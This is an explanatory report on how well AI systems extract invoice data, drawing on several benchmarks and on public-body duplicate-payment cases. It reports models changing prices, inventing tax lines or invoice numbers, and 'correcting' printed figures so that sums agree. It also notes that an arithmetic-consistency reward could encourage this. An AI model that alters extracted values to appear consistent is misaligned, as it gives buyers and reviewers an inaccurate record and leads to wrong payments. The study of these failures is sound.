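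Another table listed a quantity of 7 for item 1 and 13 for item 8. All the numbers the model returned were on the page, but it combined them incorrectly, giving 8 where the correct item number was 1 and 7 where the correct quantity was 13.

Shen and colleagues sort the errors into three categories:

- **Text misinterpretation:** the model fails to match text on the page to the right field. In one case it returned a quantity of 1 where the page had "8.00 Pcs".
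- **Image-to-text errors:** the model misreads characters or misses text in the image, such as an X that it took for the Greek letter chi.
- **OCR schema ambiguity:** the recognised text or the description of a field leaves it unclear which value belongs where. The mix-ups between rows are in this category.

Images alone produced the fewest errors in total, and OCR text alone produced the most. However, a language model sorted the errors, and its explanations can be wrong. In one case, the extraction model read a part number ending in the letter I as ending in 1, but the published cause is confusion between the quantity and the item number. Some of the counted errors are harmless, such as returning item number "002" instead of "2".

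The researchers then rewrote the prompt to clarify the field descriptions, set stricter format rules and tell the model to check its output against the schema. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's mean F1 from 76.8 to 78.9. They had designed the changes after studying errors on the same two datasets, so the gain could be smaller on new documents. They tested the new prompt only with images, so it is unclear whether it would have helped as much with OCR text.

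Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the study's scores are now less useful than its examples, which show what errors to test for.

### Why other invoice tests gave higher scores

Berghaus and colleagues reported much better results in September 2025. Their best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 96.50% of fields right on clean invoices, 92.71% on scanned invoices and 87.46% on scanned receipts. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their results can be roughly compared. Given images, it scored 92.07% on the scanned invoices but had a mean F1 of only 72.6 on SAP's documents.

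Much of the difference probably comes from which fields the researchers asked the models to extract. The scanned invoices have seven labelled fields: the invoice number, purchase order number, two dates, the amount due, the total and the tax. The receipts have four: company, address, date and total. Neither set includes line items, so the scores on real scans don't measure whether the models could put a quantity in the right row. Only the 500 clean invoices, which are synthetic, include line items. All three datasets are public, and Berghaus and colleagues warn that the models may have seen them in training.

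A buyer comparing products should therefore ask whether an advertised accuracy figure includes line items. A system could score above 90% on the header fields of scanned invoices and still be unsafe to use for entering orders.

### Lists that stop early

ExtractBench tests line items, and its scoring method separates wrong values from missing rows. A program breaks each output into single values and pairs the returned rows with the expected rows in whatever way leaves the fewest mismatches, so row order doesn't matter. After the program standardises dates and spacing, values must match exactly, apart from a few declared exceptions. For example, 479.99 doesn't count as 480.00. A missing row lowers recall, and an invented row lowers precision. A field correctly left blank counts as right, which makes forms with many blanks somewhat easier. Every document has equal weight, and a document that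 a system fails to process scores zero.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages, 69.8% on those of 11 to 50 pages and 27.9% on longer ones. On the longest documents, 83.7% of the values it returned were correct (precision), but it correctly returned only 26.5% of the expected values (recall). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limits on how much text a model can handle in one pass.

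If a haulier's monthly invoice listed 2,000 deliveries over 60 pages and a system stopped after 500, it would return 500 plausible rows, each of which would pass a spot check. Adding up the rows and comparing the sum with the printed net total would show that some were missing. A long purchase order without a total can't be checked this way, and the seller would not ship the items the system missed.

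The score of 87.9% on short documents understates Gemini's accuracy. Gemini returned nothing for any of the 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields, and 21 of those were short. Without those 21, its average on short documents is about 96%. The schema for the Lindner invoice has about 20 fields, so this limit would rarely affect ordinary invoices. The result for long documents is less certain than the others because it comes from only 20 documents.

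### Accuracy and price

LlamaExtract Agentic Plus scored highest over all 370 documents, at 95.6%, followed by Codex with GPT-5.5 at 93.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered in a single pass, scored 79.8%. The average cost per page was 8.1 cents for LlamaExtract, 27.8 cents for Codex and 1.0 cent for Gemini.

Short documents cost more per page, at 8.3 cents for LlamaExtract, 35.8 cents for Codex and 1.2 cents for Gemini. At those prices, a company with 10,000 two-page invoices a month would pay about $1,660, $7,160 or $240 respectively. More expensive models didn't always score higher. Three Gemini models that Zhang and colleagues compared in single-pass use all scored between 78% and 80%, although the most expensive cost more than 20 times as much per page as the cheapest.

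LlamaIndex's employees chose the documents, wrote the scoring rules and set up the competing systems. They published the data and code, so competitors can check the results. But they ran Codex and Gemini at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how long a model works on a problem. LlamaExtract's two-point lead over Codex might disappear at a different setting.

### Pointing to the right place on the page

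A source location helps a reviewer catch a swapped column. If the reviewer clicks on the quantity 40 and the software highlights a number under "Unit price", the mistake is obvious. An auditor can also use the location to trace a figure back to the document.

ExtractBench measures how well systems provide these locations. A location counts only if the value is right and the area shared by the system's box and the correct box is at least half of the area they cover together. The best system, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, had an F1 of 46.4% by this measure. When it only had to name the correct page, it scored 84.9%.

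The word-level test is strict because the correct boxes fit tightly around the words. Suppose the box around "480.00" is 20 units wide and 10 high. A system that leaves a margin of 3 units on every side draws a box of 26 by 16. The overlap is 200 / 416, or 48%, so the location counts as wrong, although a reviewer would see the number immediately. The page-level score is less strict, but it is of little use for a one-page invoice.

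Codex, Gemini and the other general-purpose systems scored zero on both measures because they don't return locations by default, and the instructions didn't ask for them. In *ExtractBench Pro*, a harder test that LlamaIndex published in November, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the coding agents for locations. Codex with GPT-6 Astra had the best word-level score, 72.2%, ahead of LlamaExtract's best version at 66.2%. The two tests used different documents, so these scores don't measure progress since July, but they show that a general-purpose agent can often provide a source location when asked.

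### Documents built to be hard

By late 2026 many systems scored above 95% on most existing tests, which made them hard to tell apart. For ExtractBench Pro, the researchers generated 100 artificial documents with 144,141 expected values. They tried candidate documents on existing systems and looked for those that few or no systems could extract perfectly. When a task was too easy, they made it harder.

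In the main comparison, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 got 61 of the 100 documents entirely right, Codex with GPT-6 Astra got 59, and the best version of LlamaExtract got 56. For 84 documents, at least one of the three systems got everything right. In a separate experiment, raising the reasoning effort from low to extra high increased the number of documents Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 got entirely right from 32 to 64. An effect that large is another reason to distrust small differences in the July test, where Codex ran at low effort.

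Many of the errors occur because a system misses a rule printed elsewhere in the document. One investment report contains a table of holdings and several amendments, with a note that a certain type of amendment replaces all earlier tables. A system that misses the last replacement can copy the old table perfectly and still get 308 of the document's 3,986 values wrong. The same could happen with a purchase order that includes a revised list of items. In another document, LlamaExtract's competitor Reducto classified three unpaid order forms as paid.

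Rows also still go missing. Codex with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, returned 91 of the 1,277 result rows in a patient record, with a message that it had included only the first weekly report. Software that takes the finished record and ignores the message would treat the list as complete.

High average scores can hide these failures. On documents with complicated rules of interpretation, LlamaExtract's best version averaged an F1 of 99.7% but got only 36% of the documents entirely right. The documents in this group have about 5,500 values each, so an error rate of 0.3% would mean about 17 wrong values in a typical one.

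### How far this applies to ordinary invoices

The result of 61 out of 100 is a poor estimate of how often software gets an ordinary invoice right because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, documents with so many difficulties don't represent normal work. To test whether the pages look realistic, they showed six volunteers a real page beside an artificial one. The volunteers identified the real page 37.9% of the time, which the researchers compare with the 50% expected from guessing. But volunteers could also decline to answer, so a figure below 50% doesn't show that they couldn't tell the difference.

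The July test includes a small group of documents closer to everyday work: 17 invoices, receipts and purchase orders totalling 46 pages. Most systems did well on them, and the ranking differed from the overall one. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 99.2%, Codex 98.2%, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus 97.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 97.1%. Qwen3.6 35B, an open model that a company can run itself, also scored 97.1%. LlamaExtract's large overall lead over Gemini shrinks to 0.3 percentage points on these documents, but it still costs about seven times as much per page.

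Seventeen documents are too few to rank these systems reliably, because scoring 50% instead of 100% on just one of them would lower a system's average by about three points. A system that averages 97% could also still make costly mistakes, because the average doesn't show whether the wrong values are misspelt descriptions or swapped quantities.

A company could learn more by testing extraction on its own documents. The sample should include the longest documents the company receives and those from the suppliers and customers with the most awkward tables. The test should count missing rows and wrong quantities separately from other errors, and purchase orders separately from invoices, because an order with a swapped quantity and price can go straight to the warehouse.

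## Amounts altered to make the sum agree: the ReceiptBench study

Adding up an invoice's rows to find missing ones is one of several arithmetic checks that cost almost nothing, but they are useful only if the software has copied the numbers from the page. In tests on ReceiptBench, a collection of receipts and invoices, Wang and colleagues found that language models sometimes changed a price or invented a tax line so that the items added up to the total.

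### The sums on an invoice

A simple invoice should pass four checks:

- quantity × unit price = line amount
- sum of line amounts = net total
- net total × tax rate = tax
- net total + tax = total

Discounts, freight and part payments require longer formulas. OpenPeppol, an association that publishes specifications for electronic invoices, sets them out in full. In plain words they are:

```
line amount = quantity × unit price / base quantity
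              + line charges − line discounts
net total   = sum of line amounts
              − invoice discounts + invoice charges
tax         = taxable amount × rate, added up over all rates
total       = net total + tax
amount due  = total − amount already paid + rounding
```

The base quantity is the number of units the price covers. In one of OpenPeppol's examples, a price of 200 covers two units, so ten units cost 1,000.

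Suppose Lindner gives a 10% discount on the whole order and adds a 25.00 freight charge. The net total is then 580.00 − 58.00 + 25.00 = 547.00, VAT is 109.40 and the total is 656.40. A program that uses only the simple formulas would compare 580.00 with 547.00 and reject a correct invoice. The schema therefore needs fields for discounts and charges, which the earlier Lindner record lacks.

The schema should also separate the total from the amount due. Wang and colleagues describe a hotel bill with charges of $79.33 and a balance due of $0.00, because the guest had already paid. One model returned 0.00 as the total, which ReceiptBench marks as wrong. That makes sense for an expense claim, but an accounts payable department that paid $79.33 would be paying the bill a second time.

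Correct invoices can be off by a cent because of rounding. If three lines cost 0.99 each and the tax rate is 20%, rounding the tax on each line gives 0.60 in total, while taxing the sum of 2.97 gives 0.59. Checks therefore allow a tolerance. OpenPeppol's *IBR-071-OM*, a rule for Oman, allows a difference of 0.01 when checking quantity times price, and a Norwegian rule, anskaffelser.dev's *NONAT T10 R026*, allows 0.02. A Portuguese rule, ecosio's *VRBL-INV-PT-2p1-12*, allows a difference of one euro between the sum of the individual discounts and their stated total, with a warning that the customer may not accept this. A tolerance of one euro would also miss many errors where only the cents were misread.

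### What the sums catch and miss

If software misreads one digit in one amount, at least one check fails, unless the difference is within the tolerance. Suppose it reads the lamp amount as 430.00 instead of 480.00. The line check and the net check both fail, and the lamp amount is the only value they share, so the program can point a reviewer to it. Other errors pass every check:

| Error on the Lindner invoice | Checks that fail |
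|---|---|
| Lamp amount read as 430.00 | Line amount, net total |
| Cable trays missing, printed totals kept | Net total |
| Cable trays missing, totals recalculated as 480.00, 96.00 and 576.00 | None |
| Quantity and unit price swapped | None |
| Every decimal comma ignored | None |
| Euros recorded as dollars | None |
| Wrong invoice number or date | None |

Austrian invoices often use a decimal comma, as in 696,00. If software ignores every comma, it reads the cost of the lamps as 12 × 4,000 = 48,000 and the total as 69,600. Every amount is 100 times too large, so both sides of each formula still agree. In an experiment in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Claude Opus 5.5 checked an inflated total against line items at the same wrong scale and concluded that they matched.

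Fixed conversion rules can also cause scale errors. Jin and colleagues treat the last dot or comma as the decimal separator if one or two digits follow it, and remove all other dots and commas. This works for 696,00 and 1.200,50, but it would turn a unit price of 0.125 into 125, and OpenPeppol sets no limit on the number of decimals in a unit price. Jin and colleagues applied the rule only to header fields, which don't include unit prices. Models can also drop decimals themselves. *LinguDistill* (2026) reports that a small research model returned 5 for 5.04 and 25 for 25.9.

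Currency errors pass the arithmetic checks because the formulas don't include the currency. Wang and colleagues found that models often took an ambiguous "$" to mean US dollars, even when the seller's address pointed to Canada or Australia. To catch errors of scale or currency, a buyer has to compare the invoice with another record, such as the purchase order or the supplier's earlier invoices.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, arithmetic and format rules added little to the other evidence about whether a value was right. Most wrong values were well formed, such as the document's print date in place of the invoice date.

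### ReceiptBench's documents and scores

Wang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, published ReceiptBench in May 2026. It contains images of 10,656 real documents, 98% of them in English. Receipts for purchases and meals make up 43.5%, and most of the rest are travel tickets and hotel bills, so the collection is more like expense claims than supplier invoices. The researchers held back 2,000 documents for testing and used the others for training.

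The schema has 19 fields, including a list of line items. Each item has a description, an amount and a marker showing whether it is a tax. Items have no quantity or unit price, so ReceiptBench doesn't test whether models extract those correctly. The scoring program pairs the returned items with the correct ones by comparing their descriptions, but it never pairs items whose amounts differ by more than 0.05. A larger change to an amount therefore counts as two errors, an extra item and a missing one.

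These are the main F1 scores:

| Model | All fields | Line items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.737 | 0.578 |
| GPT-5 | 0.708 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 0.655 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on examples | 0.774 | 0.646 |
| Same model, with reinforcement learning added | 0.795 | 0.637 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model has only 8 billion parameters, but it was trained on more than 8,600 documents from the same collection. Gemini and GPT-5 had just one worked example in their instructions, so the comparison favours the small model, as the earlier test on bank checks did.

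Google has since released Gemini 4, and OpenAI has released several GPT-6 models, but none of them seems to have a published ReceiptBench score. They would probably score higher on line items, given how well current systems do on other table tests.

### A billing error that disappears

Wang and colleagues examined the errors of Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and attributed 516 of Gemini's and 248 of Qwen's to invention. Qwen more often left values out, with 849 omissions. When a document had no invoice number, Gemini often made up a plausible one. A made-up number can do harm because companies use invoice numbers to recognise bills they have already paid.

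In the line items, models, Gemini in particular, sometimes changed the price of an item or added a tax that wasn't on the page, which made the list agree with the total. When a document showed no total, they sometimes added up the items to supply one, and made mistakes in the addition.

Suppose Lindner sends this invoice, with VAT included in the prices:

```
Desk lamp      12 × 48.00      576.00
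Cable tray      5 × 20.00      100.00

Total                          696.00
```

The lines add up to 676.00. Lindner had agreed to cut the price of a tray from 24.00 to 20.00, but Lindner's software changed the line and not the total. If the amounts are extracted as printed, the sum check fails, and someone at the buyer asks Lindner about the extra 20.00.

If the model returns 120.00 for the trays instead, the lines add up to 696.00 and the buyer overpays by 20.00. A schema with quantities and unit prices might expose the change, because 5 × 20.00 is not 120.00, but the model could also change the unit price to 24.00. Inventing a tax line of 20.00 would also make the sum agree, and would add a tax charge to the buyer's accounts that isn't on the invoice. If the buyer has a purchase order with the agreed price, it should reveal the overcharge.

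How often this happens is unknown. Wang and colleagues describe the altered prices as occasional but don't count them. Their collection is poorly suited to measuring the problem because they required the correct line-item answers for each document to be consistent with its total. An invoice like Lindner's might have failed that requirement. An outsider also can't tell from a few examples whether a model adjusted a number to fit the sum or misread it.

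### False sums in handwriting

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, separated these two explanations by testing models on handwritten equations with a deliberate error, such as 37 × 9 = 533, where the correct product is 333. A model that returns 333 may have corrected the error, or it may have misread the 5 as a 3. So they measured how often each model confused one digit with another when the arithmetic could not help, for example when a triangle replaced the multiplication sign. From this they calculated how many apparent corrections misreading alone would produce.

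Ten open models each read 300 new false equations three times. They made 431 corrections in total, about ten times the 42 expected from misreading. For nine of the ten, the evidence was strong enough to conclude that they made at least twice as many corrections as misreading would explain. The same was true of two recent commercial models. GPT-6 Luna made 31 corrections, or 3.4% of its readings, compared with 4 expected from misreading. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, compared with 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, too few to rule out misreading as the main cause.

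The models could often read the digit they had changed. Half of the 431 corrections involved digits that the same model had read correctly every time in images without the operator or equals sign. When the researchers supplied the equations as typed text, no model corrected more than 0.7% of them. A language model may therefore be less likely to alter an amount when working from OCR text than from the image, though it will repeat any OCR mistakes.

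Most invoices are printed, and printed digits are easier to read than handwritten ones, so the rate on invoices is probably lower. But print doesn't eliminate the problem. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 pictures of signs, labels and other objects with a misspelt word, such as "ieopard" beside a leopard. Fifteen models replaced between 8% and 59% of the words with the usual spelling, even though the print was clear. The pictures were designed to prompt this mistake, so those rates are weak evidence about amounts on invoices.

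### Keeping the printed numbers

One remedy is to have the model copy each value exactly as printed and leave conversion and arithmetic to ordinary code. The prompt in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a document-reading model, includes the instruction "Keep the values exactly as shown". ReceiptBench requires the total both as printed and in a standard format. If the record contains "696,00", a program can apply the supplier's number format, and a reviewer can check the conversion.

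Instructions alone do not stop the corrections. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama told the models to transcribe exactly what was written, even if the equation was wrong, all ten made fewer corrections, but six still clearly made more than twice as many as misreading would explain. More reasoning may not help either. One Qwen model kept correcting equations with its reasoning mode on, and Cheng and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two smaller Qwen models rewrote more words than the ordinary versions.

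Hiding the rest of the page works better. When Cheng and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 only the target word and a narrow margin, the share of words it rewrote fell from 30% to 6%, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 90%. An invoice system could do the same with amounts, so that the model reads "100.00" without seeing the total. The crop should contain the whole amount, because accuracy on correct equations fell by at least 24 percentage points when Kawakatsu and Ishiyama cropped every symbol separately.

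*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends finding each value in the source document before checking any sums. On Lindner's invoice, this would expose the altered tray amount, because 120.00 appears nowhere on the page. It might not expose an invented tax of 20.00, because that number appears as the unit price of a tray. So the program also has to check that the number is next to a suitable label, such as "VAT".

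When the extracted amounts don't add up, the software should send the invoice to a person or read the page again from scratch. If it tells the model that the lines are 20.00 short and asks for a corrected record, the easiest way for the model to comply is to change a line amount.

### A second reader

Having the same model read a document again is a weak check. Jin and colleagues had two models read each document five times and measured how well agreement between a model's readings separated right values from wrong ones. On real invoices the two models scored 0.73 and 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Many errors were systematic, so the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

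Adding a different model helps more. Jin and colleagues' system could accept 49% of invoice fields at a 10% error limit when it used two models, but only 39% or 43% when it used one, depending on the model.

The benefit depends on whether the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 2% of amounts wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04% of amounts. If half of one reader's errors also appear in the other's output, both are wrong on 1%, and comparing them misses the error wherever they return the same wrong amount. Two multimodal models that adjust prices to fit a total could easily both return 120.00 for Lindner's trays.

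Traditional OCR is a better cross-check in this respect, because it has no language model that could replace the printed text with a more plausible answer. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled letters in some words on printed pages. Traditional OCR programs restored none of the scrambled words to their normal spelling, while Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% and olmOCR, a model built for reading documents, restored 59%. Gemini 3 Flash also restored none, so not every language model does this. However, OCR programs make plenty of other mistakes, and each disagreement takes a reviewer's time.

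### Blank fields and the penalty for inventing

A model can leave a field blank only if the schema permits it. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured output from images, tells the model to return a placeholder such as "#" when a required text value is missing. If the missing value must come from a fixed list with no default, the model must return the first option. With a list that begins with USD, the model would therefore record US dollars for an invoice that states no currency, and nothing in the record would show that the currency was missing.

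A model may invent a value even when it is allowed to leave the field blank. Wang and colleagues told Gemini to return an empty string wherever a value was missing, but it still made up invoice numbers. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports that models also invented values when something covered the relevant part of the page.

Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to discourage invention. For each field, the model received:

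- between 0 and 1 for returning a value that was on the page, depending on how close it was
- 0.3 for correctly leaving a field blank
- −0.5 for inventing a value
- 0 for leaving out a value that was on the page

In the 8-billion-parameter model, invented invoice numbers fell from 398 to 142. Wrong or invented line items fell by only 20%, from 2,079 to 1,664. The F1 score for line items dropped slightly, which suggests that the model also left out more real items. The same training lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's overall score from 0.650 to 0.447.

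The penalty is also mild. Let *p* be the probability that a field is on the page, and suppose the model always reads it correctly when it is. Returning a value scores *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, and leaving the field blank scores 0.3(1 − *p*). Returning a value is therefore better whenever *p* is above 44%. A company that wanted a blank unless the probability was at least 90% would need a penalty of 8.7 instead of 0.5.

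Even a much larger penalty would do little to prevent altered amounts, because it applies only when the correct answer is blank. If a price is on the page, a wrong price scores at least 0, so guessing is never worse than leaving the field blank. Wang and colleagues also mention a reward for consistent arithmetic, but their published formula has no term for it. Such a reward could encourage more alterations, since a model can earn it by changing a line until the sum agrees.

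## What wrong payments cost: cases from public bodies

The tests described so far count wrong fields but do not measure whether those errors lead to wrong payments. Public bodies provide better evidence of what errors cost, because auditors and journalists publish their payment mistakes. In Somerset, England, a fault in invoice scanning was the cause, according to one account. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, staff appear to have mistyped amounts. In Richmond, Virginia, the city auditor is still looking for the cause.

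### Somerset: a cheque, then an automatic payment

Southwest One was a joint venture between IBM, Somerset County Council, Taunton Deane Borough Council and Avon and Somerset Police. It ran the three public bodies' finances and moved them to SAP accounting software in 2009. Over the next two years it paid about 2,200 bills twice, at a cost of £4.6 million, according to the BBC's *Somerset IT firm SouthWest One's invoice error of £4.6m*. The new system was slow to pay, so finance staff sent suppliers cheques, and the system then paid the same bills automatically. The largest overpayment was £800,000, to the bus company First Group.

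Jesse (2011) traces the delays to a scanning problem in the initial set-up of the software. Staff at Southwest One could not tell the county council where an invoice was in the system or whether it was about to be paid, so they bypassed scanning and wrote cheques for urgent cases such as foster carers. Jesse worked for Basware, which sells invoice automation. SAP, however, told Rossi in *SouthWest One overpaid suppliers £4m in SAP glitch* that the software had no fault and that the problem was a business process in which invoices went into the system twice. SAP also had an interest in defending its software, but the two explanations could both be true, since a scanning fault would give staff a reason to enter an invoice by a second route.

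None of these accounts mentions a misread value. The software may have read every invoice correctly and still contributed to the loss, because staff couldn't see what it was doing with them.

A duplicate check covering both cheques and automatic payments would have stopped most of these duplicate payments. If a clerk records each cheque against the supplier and invoice number, the automatic run can detect that the invoice has been paid. But the check also needs a supplier master file without duplicate records. *IBM struggles with SAP two years on* (Collins, 2012) reproduces a county audit committee report that found many duplicate supplier records still in the system. Staff who could not find a supplier might ask for another record. If the cheque is under one record and the invoice under another, a search for the same supplier and invoice number will miss the earlier payment.

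Manual checking may also have lapsed. According to The Register's *Somerset County Council to review 'shambolic' SAP system* (2009), opposition councillors alleged in June 2009 that the county was paying invoices under £20,000 without checking their validity, as an emergency measure. The duplicates averaged about £2,100, so at most about 230 of the 2,200 could have been for £20,000 or more.

Southwest One noticed the problem soon after the 2009 launch, but the public learned of it only in 2011, through a freedom of information request. By then the three bodies had recovered more than 95% of the money:

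| Body | Paid twice | Still owed in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Somerset County Council | £3.6 million | £169,000 |
| Taunton Deane Borough Council | £517,000 | £12,200 |
| Avon and Somerset Police | £404,000 | £10,426 |

The county expected to recover £110,000 of its £169,000 in instalments. These figures exclude the cost of recovering the money. If each duplicate took £50 of staff time, that cost would total £110,000, more than half of the amount still missing.

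### Veterans Affairs: $238 becomes $238,000

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays tuition for veterans who are retraining. In July 2016 the University of Missouri billed it $238, and the department's records show a payment of $238,000. *Potential Payment Errors Made by Veteran Readiness and Employment Service* (Reinkemeyer, 2020) lists this among 350 suspected keying errors. In another, a bill for $4,495 from California State University in Sacramento became a payment of $44,950. In a third, someone apparently swapped two digits and paid Fresno Pacific University $6,314 instead of $3,614.

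The department's inspector general found these errors because staff often typed the invoice amount into a free-text note beside the payment. Analysts found a usable amount in the notes for 802,461 of 1,869,082 payments from 2014 to 2019. They then searched those payments for overpayments of more than $10 in which the amount paid had extra or swapped digits. They found 350, about one in every 2,300 payments with a usable amount, which came to $553,674.

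That rate of 0.04% is a rough human baseline for one field. It omits underpayments, although swapping digits can lower an amount as easily as raise it, and other kinds of error. The analysts excluded a payment of $25,997 whose note listed $1,845.93, because the difference fitted neither pattern. However, some of the 350 are probably mistakes in the note. One payment of $2,261 looks correct, but its note contains "$2,$260.69", which the analysts' program read as an invoice for $261.

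The baseline also counts errors that got past whatever checks the department had. Published extraction scores usually count errors before any check, so a model that reads 99% of amounts correctly isn't necessarily worse than these clerks. A fair comparison would count the wrong amounts actually paid under each process.

Most of the money was in a few payments. The Missouri error alone accounts for 43% of the total, and the ten largest errors for 71%. Among the smallest errors, bookshop bills of $179 were repeatedly paid as $197, an overpayment of $18 each time.

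A limit on unusual amounts would have stopped the Missouri payment, but the limit has to be relative. A flat limit of $50,000 would have let the $44,950 through, while a rule that held any payment several times larger than the school's usual bill should have caught both. Neither rule would catch $6,314, which is an ordinary price for tuition. The software has to compare two separate entries of the same amount to catch swapped digits. The department already had a second entry in its notes, but didn't compare the two until years after the payments.

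The inspector general did not determine whether the department had corrected any of the payments or recovered the money. The department agreed to investigate and to refer actual overpayments to its debt collection centre. The $553,674 is therefore the total of suspected overpayments, and the final loss could be much smaller.

### Richmond: a $5 million wire sent twice

Ali (2026), in *Continuous Monitoring*, reports a search for duplicates in Richmond's payments for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The city had processed 237,261 invoices worth about $5.4 billion, although 107,026 of them were one-time property tax rebates. Ali, the city auditor, used two rules:

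- Flag invoices over $500 with the same supplier name, date and amount but different invoice numbers.
- Flag invoices with the same number and amount, from the same department, paid to different suppliers.

The rules flagged 5,249 invoices. The auditors asked departments about 204 of these and concluded that 50 were duplicates, worth $5,759,563.64. They could not determine whether another 17 were duplicates. They followed up fewer than 4% of the flagged invoices, so the true number of duplicates could be considerably higher.

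A wire transfer of $5,092,722.08, which the city processed twice, made up 88% of the total. Before the review, the city had recovered this duplicate and 22 others, which averaged about $23,400. The 27 it had missed averaged about $5,600 and totaled $151,730.22.

By May 2026, departments had recovered $10,142.11 of the newly found money. Of this, $9,680.11 came from three payments that the city cancelled before they cleared the bank, and suppliers returned the other $462. The accounting system initially reissued all three cancelled payments the same day because it could not cancel invoices whose purchase orders were closed. Finance staff, who hadn't known about this limitation, had to cancel the payments again and put a manual hold on the invoices.

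*2026-11 Period 3 Open Audit Recommendations Follow-Up* (Ali, 2026) reports that the planning department later recovered another $3,953.17. That brought total recoveries to about $14,095 (Richmond Office of the City Auditor, *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026), or 9% of the newly found duplicates.

Dorset Council in England had much more success recovering its money. *Dorset council pay out over £100,000 in duplicate payments* (Bevins, 2021) reports that the council got back all but £460 of more than £100,000, mostly from businesses it had dealt with for years. A regular supplier can deduct an overpayment from its next bill, but it can also credit the wrong department. One Richmond supplier noticed that the public utilities department had paid it $22,841.28 twice, and credited the money to the information technology department. Public Utilities did not know it had overpaid until the auditors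 asked.

The obvious safeguard against most of Richmond's duplicates is to check for them before payment, using rules like the auditor's. The wire required a simpler safeguard, a lock that prevents anyone from releasing the same payment twice.

### One wrong character in an invoice number

Suppose Lindner emails invoice 2026-0417 as a PDF and also posts a paper copy. The software reads the PDF correctly but reads a zero on the scanned copy as the letter O:

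```
Number        Date          Amount    Status
2026-0417     2026-11-03    696.00    Paid
2026-O417     2026-11-03    696.00    New
```

An exact-match check on invoice numbers treats the second copy as a new bill because the two strings differ, so the buyer pays another 696.00.

The software can avoid this by removing spaces and hyphens and treating O as 0 and I as 1 before it compares the numbers. Both then become 20260417. But if the software misreads the final 7 as 1, the result is 20260411, and the numbers still don't match. Flagging every pair of numbers that differ by one character would catch this error, but it would also flag Lindner's next genuine invoice, 2026-0418.

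Richmond's first rule avoids the problem by looking for invoices with the same supplier, date and amount but different numbers. The Toronto Auditor General's *Continuous Controls Monitoring* describes a similar test, which the auditor recommended in 2013. The first rule catches both misreadings unless Lindner has two supplier records under different names. Richmond's second rule covers that situation, but only if the invoice numbers are identical. If an invoice is filed under a duplicate supplier record and its number is misread, neither rule would catch it.

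Looser matching rules also stop more genuine invoices. Of the 204 invoices that Richmond's auditors investigated, 137 were not duplicates. Staff may then try to get around the warning. A Kansas City, Missouri, audit recommended that the duplicate warning in the city's accounting software include an instruction not to alter the supplier's invoice number.

Software can also encourage people to create extra documents. The *City Accounts Payable Audit* by the Council Auditor's Office in Jacksonville, Florida, found that city departments were writing "cover letters" to serve as invoices because the financial system could process them more easily. A cover letter with its own number could make one debt look like two. The audit also found over $3.8 million in duplicate payments, which the city had since corrected, but its summary does not link them to the cover letters.

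### A three-way match with tolerances

About 26% of Richmond's duplicate payments had no purchase order, and Ali points out that such payments bypass invoice matching. The rest had one, so a purchase order alone does not prevent duplicates.

Like the arithmetic checks, a three-way match usually has tolerances, so that staff don't have to investigate every cent. Suppose Lindner's customer ordered and received 12 lamps at 40.00 and 5 trays at 20.00, and sets these limits:

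- The quantity billed may not exceed the quantity received and not yet billed.
- The unit price may be up to 2% above the price on the order.
- Charges that are not on the order may total up to 10.00.

| Invoice as recorded | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All values as ordered | No difference | Pay 696.00 |
| Trays at 20.40 each | Price 2% too high | Pay 698.40, which is 2.40 too much |
| 120 lamps | 108 more than received | Stop |
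| Freight of 25.00 added | 15.00 over the limit | Stop |
| Second copy, receipts marked as billed | Nothing left to bill | Stop |
| Second copy, receipts not marked | No difference | Pay 696.00 again |

The last two rows have the same invoice and the same order. The match stops the second copy only if the system subtracts what the supplier has already billed. This could also explain how Somerset's system, which had three-way matching, paid bills that staff had already settled by cheque. If nobody recorded the cheque against the order, the goods would still have appeared unpaid. An order for a total sum, such as 5,000.00 of office supplies over a year, has a similar weakness, because it may have enough money left to cover the second copy.

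A percentage tolerance also allows large overpayments on large orders. At 2%, a buyer could overpay by 10,000 on an order for 500,000 without any warning. A fixed cap on the difference solves this.

*Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the payment-security firm Trustmi reviewed a year of records from one global company and identified 59 invoices that the company had probably paid twice. Eight in ten had passed the standard purchase-order match, and in 61% of cases the two invoice numbers differed. Trustmi sells payment checks, so it benefits from showing that existing controls fail. Its finding that more than half of the duplicates cleared in the same payment run as the original is still useful, because it means that a duplicate check has to cover invoices waiting for payment as well as those already paid.

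### The expected cost of an error

A simple formula estimates what errors cost per invoice:

```
expected cost = chance of error × chance it is missed
                × (unrecovered amount + handling cost)
```

Suppose 1% of invoices have an error that would lead to a second payment, and other checks miss one in ten of these. The buyer eventually recovers 90% of the money, and each case takes 50.00 of staff time. For the Lindner invoice and an invoice for 500,000, the expected costs are:

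- Lindner: 0.01 × 0.1 × (69.60 + 50.00) = 0.12
- Large invoice: 0.01 × 0.1 × (50,000 + 50.00) = 50.05

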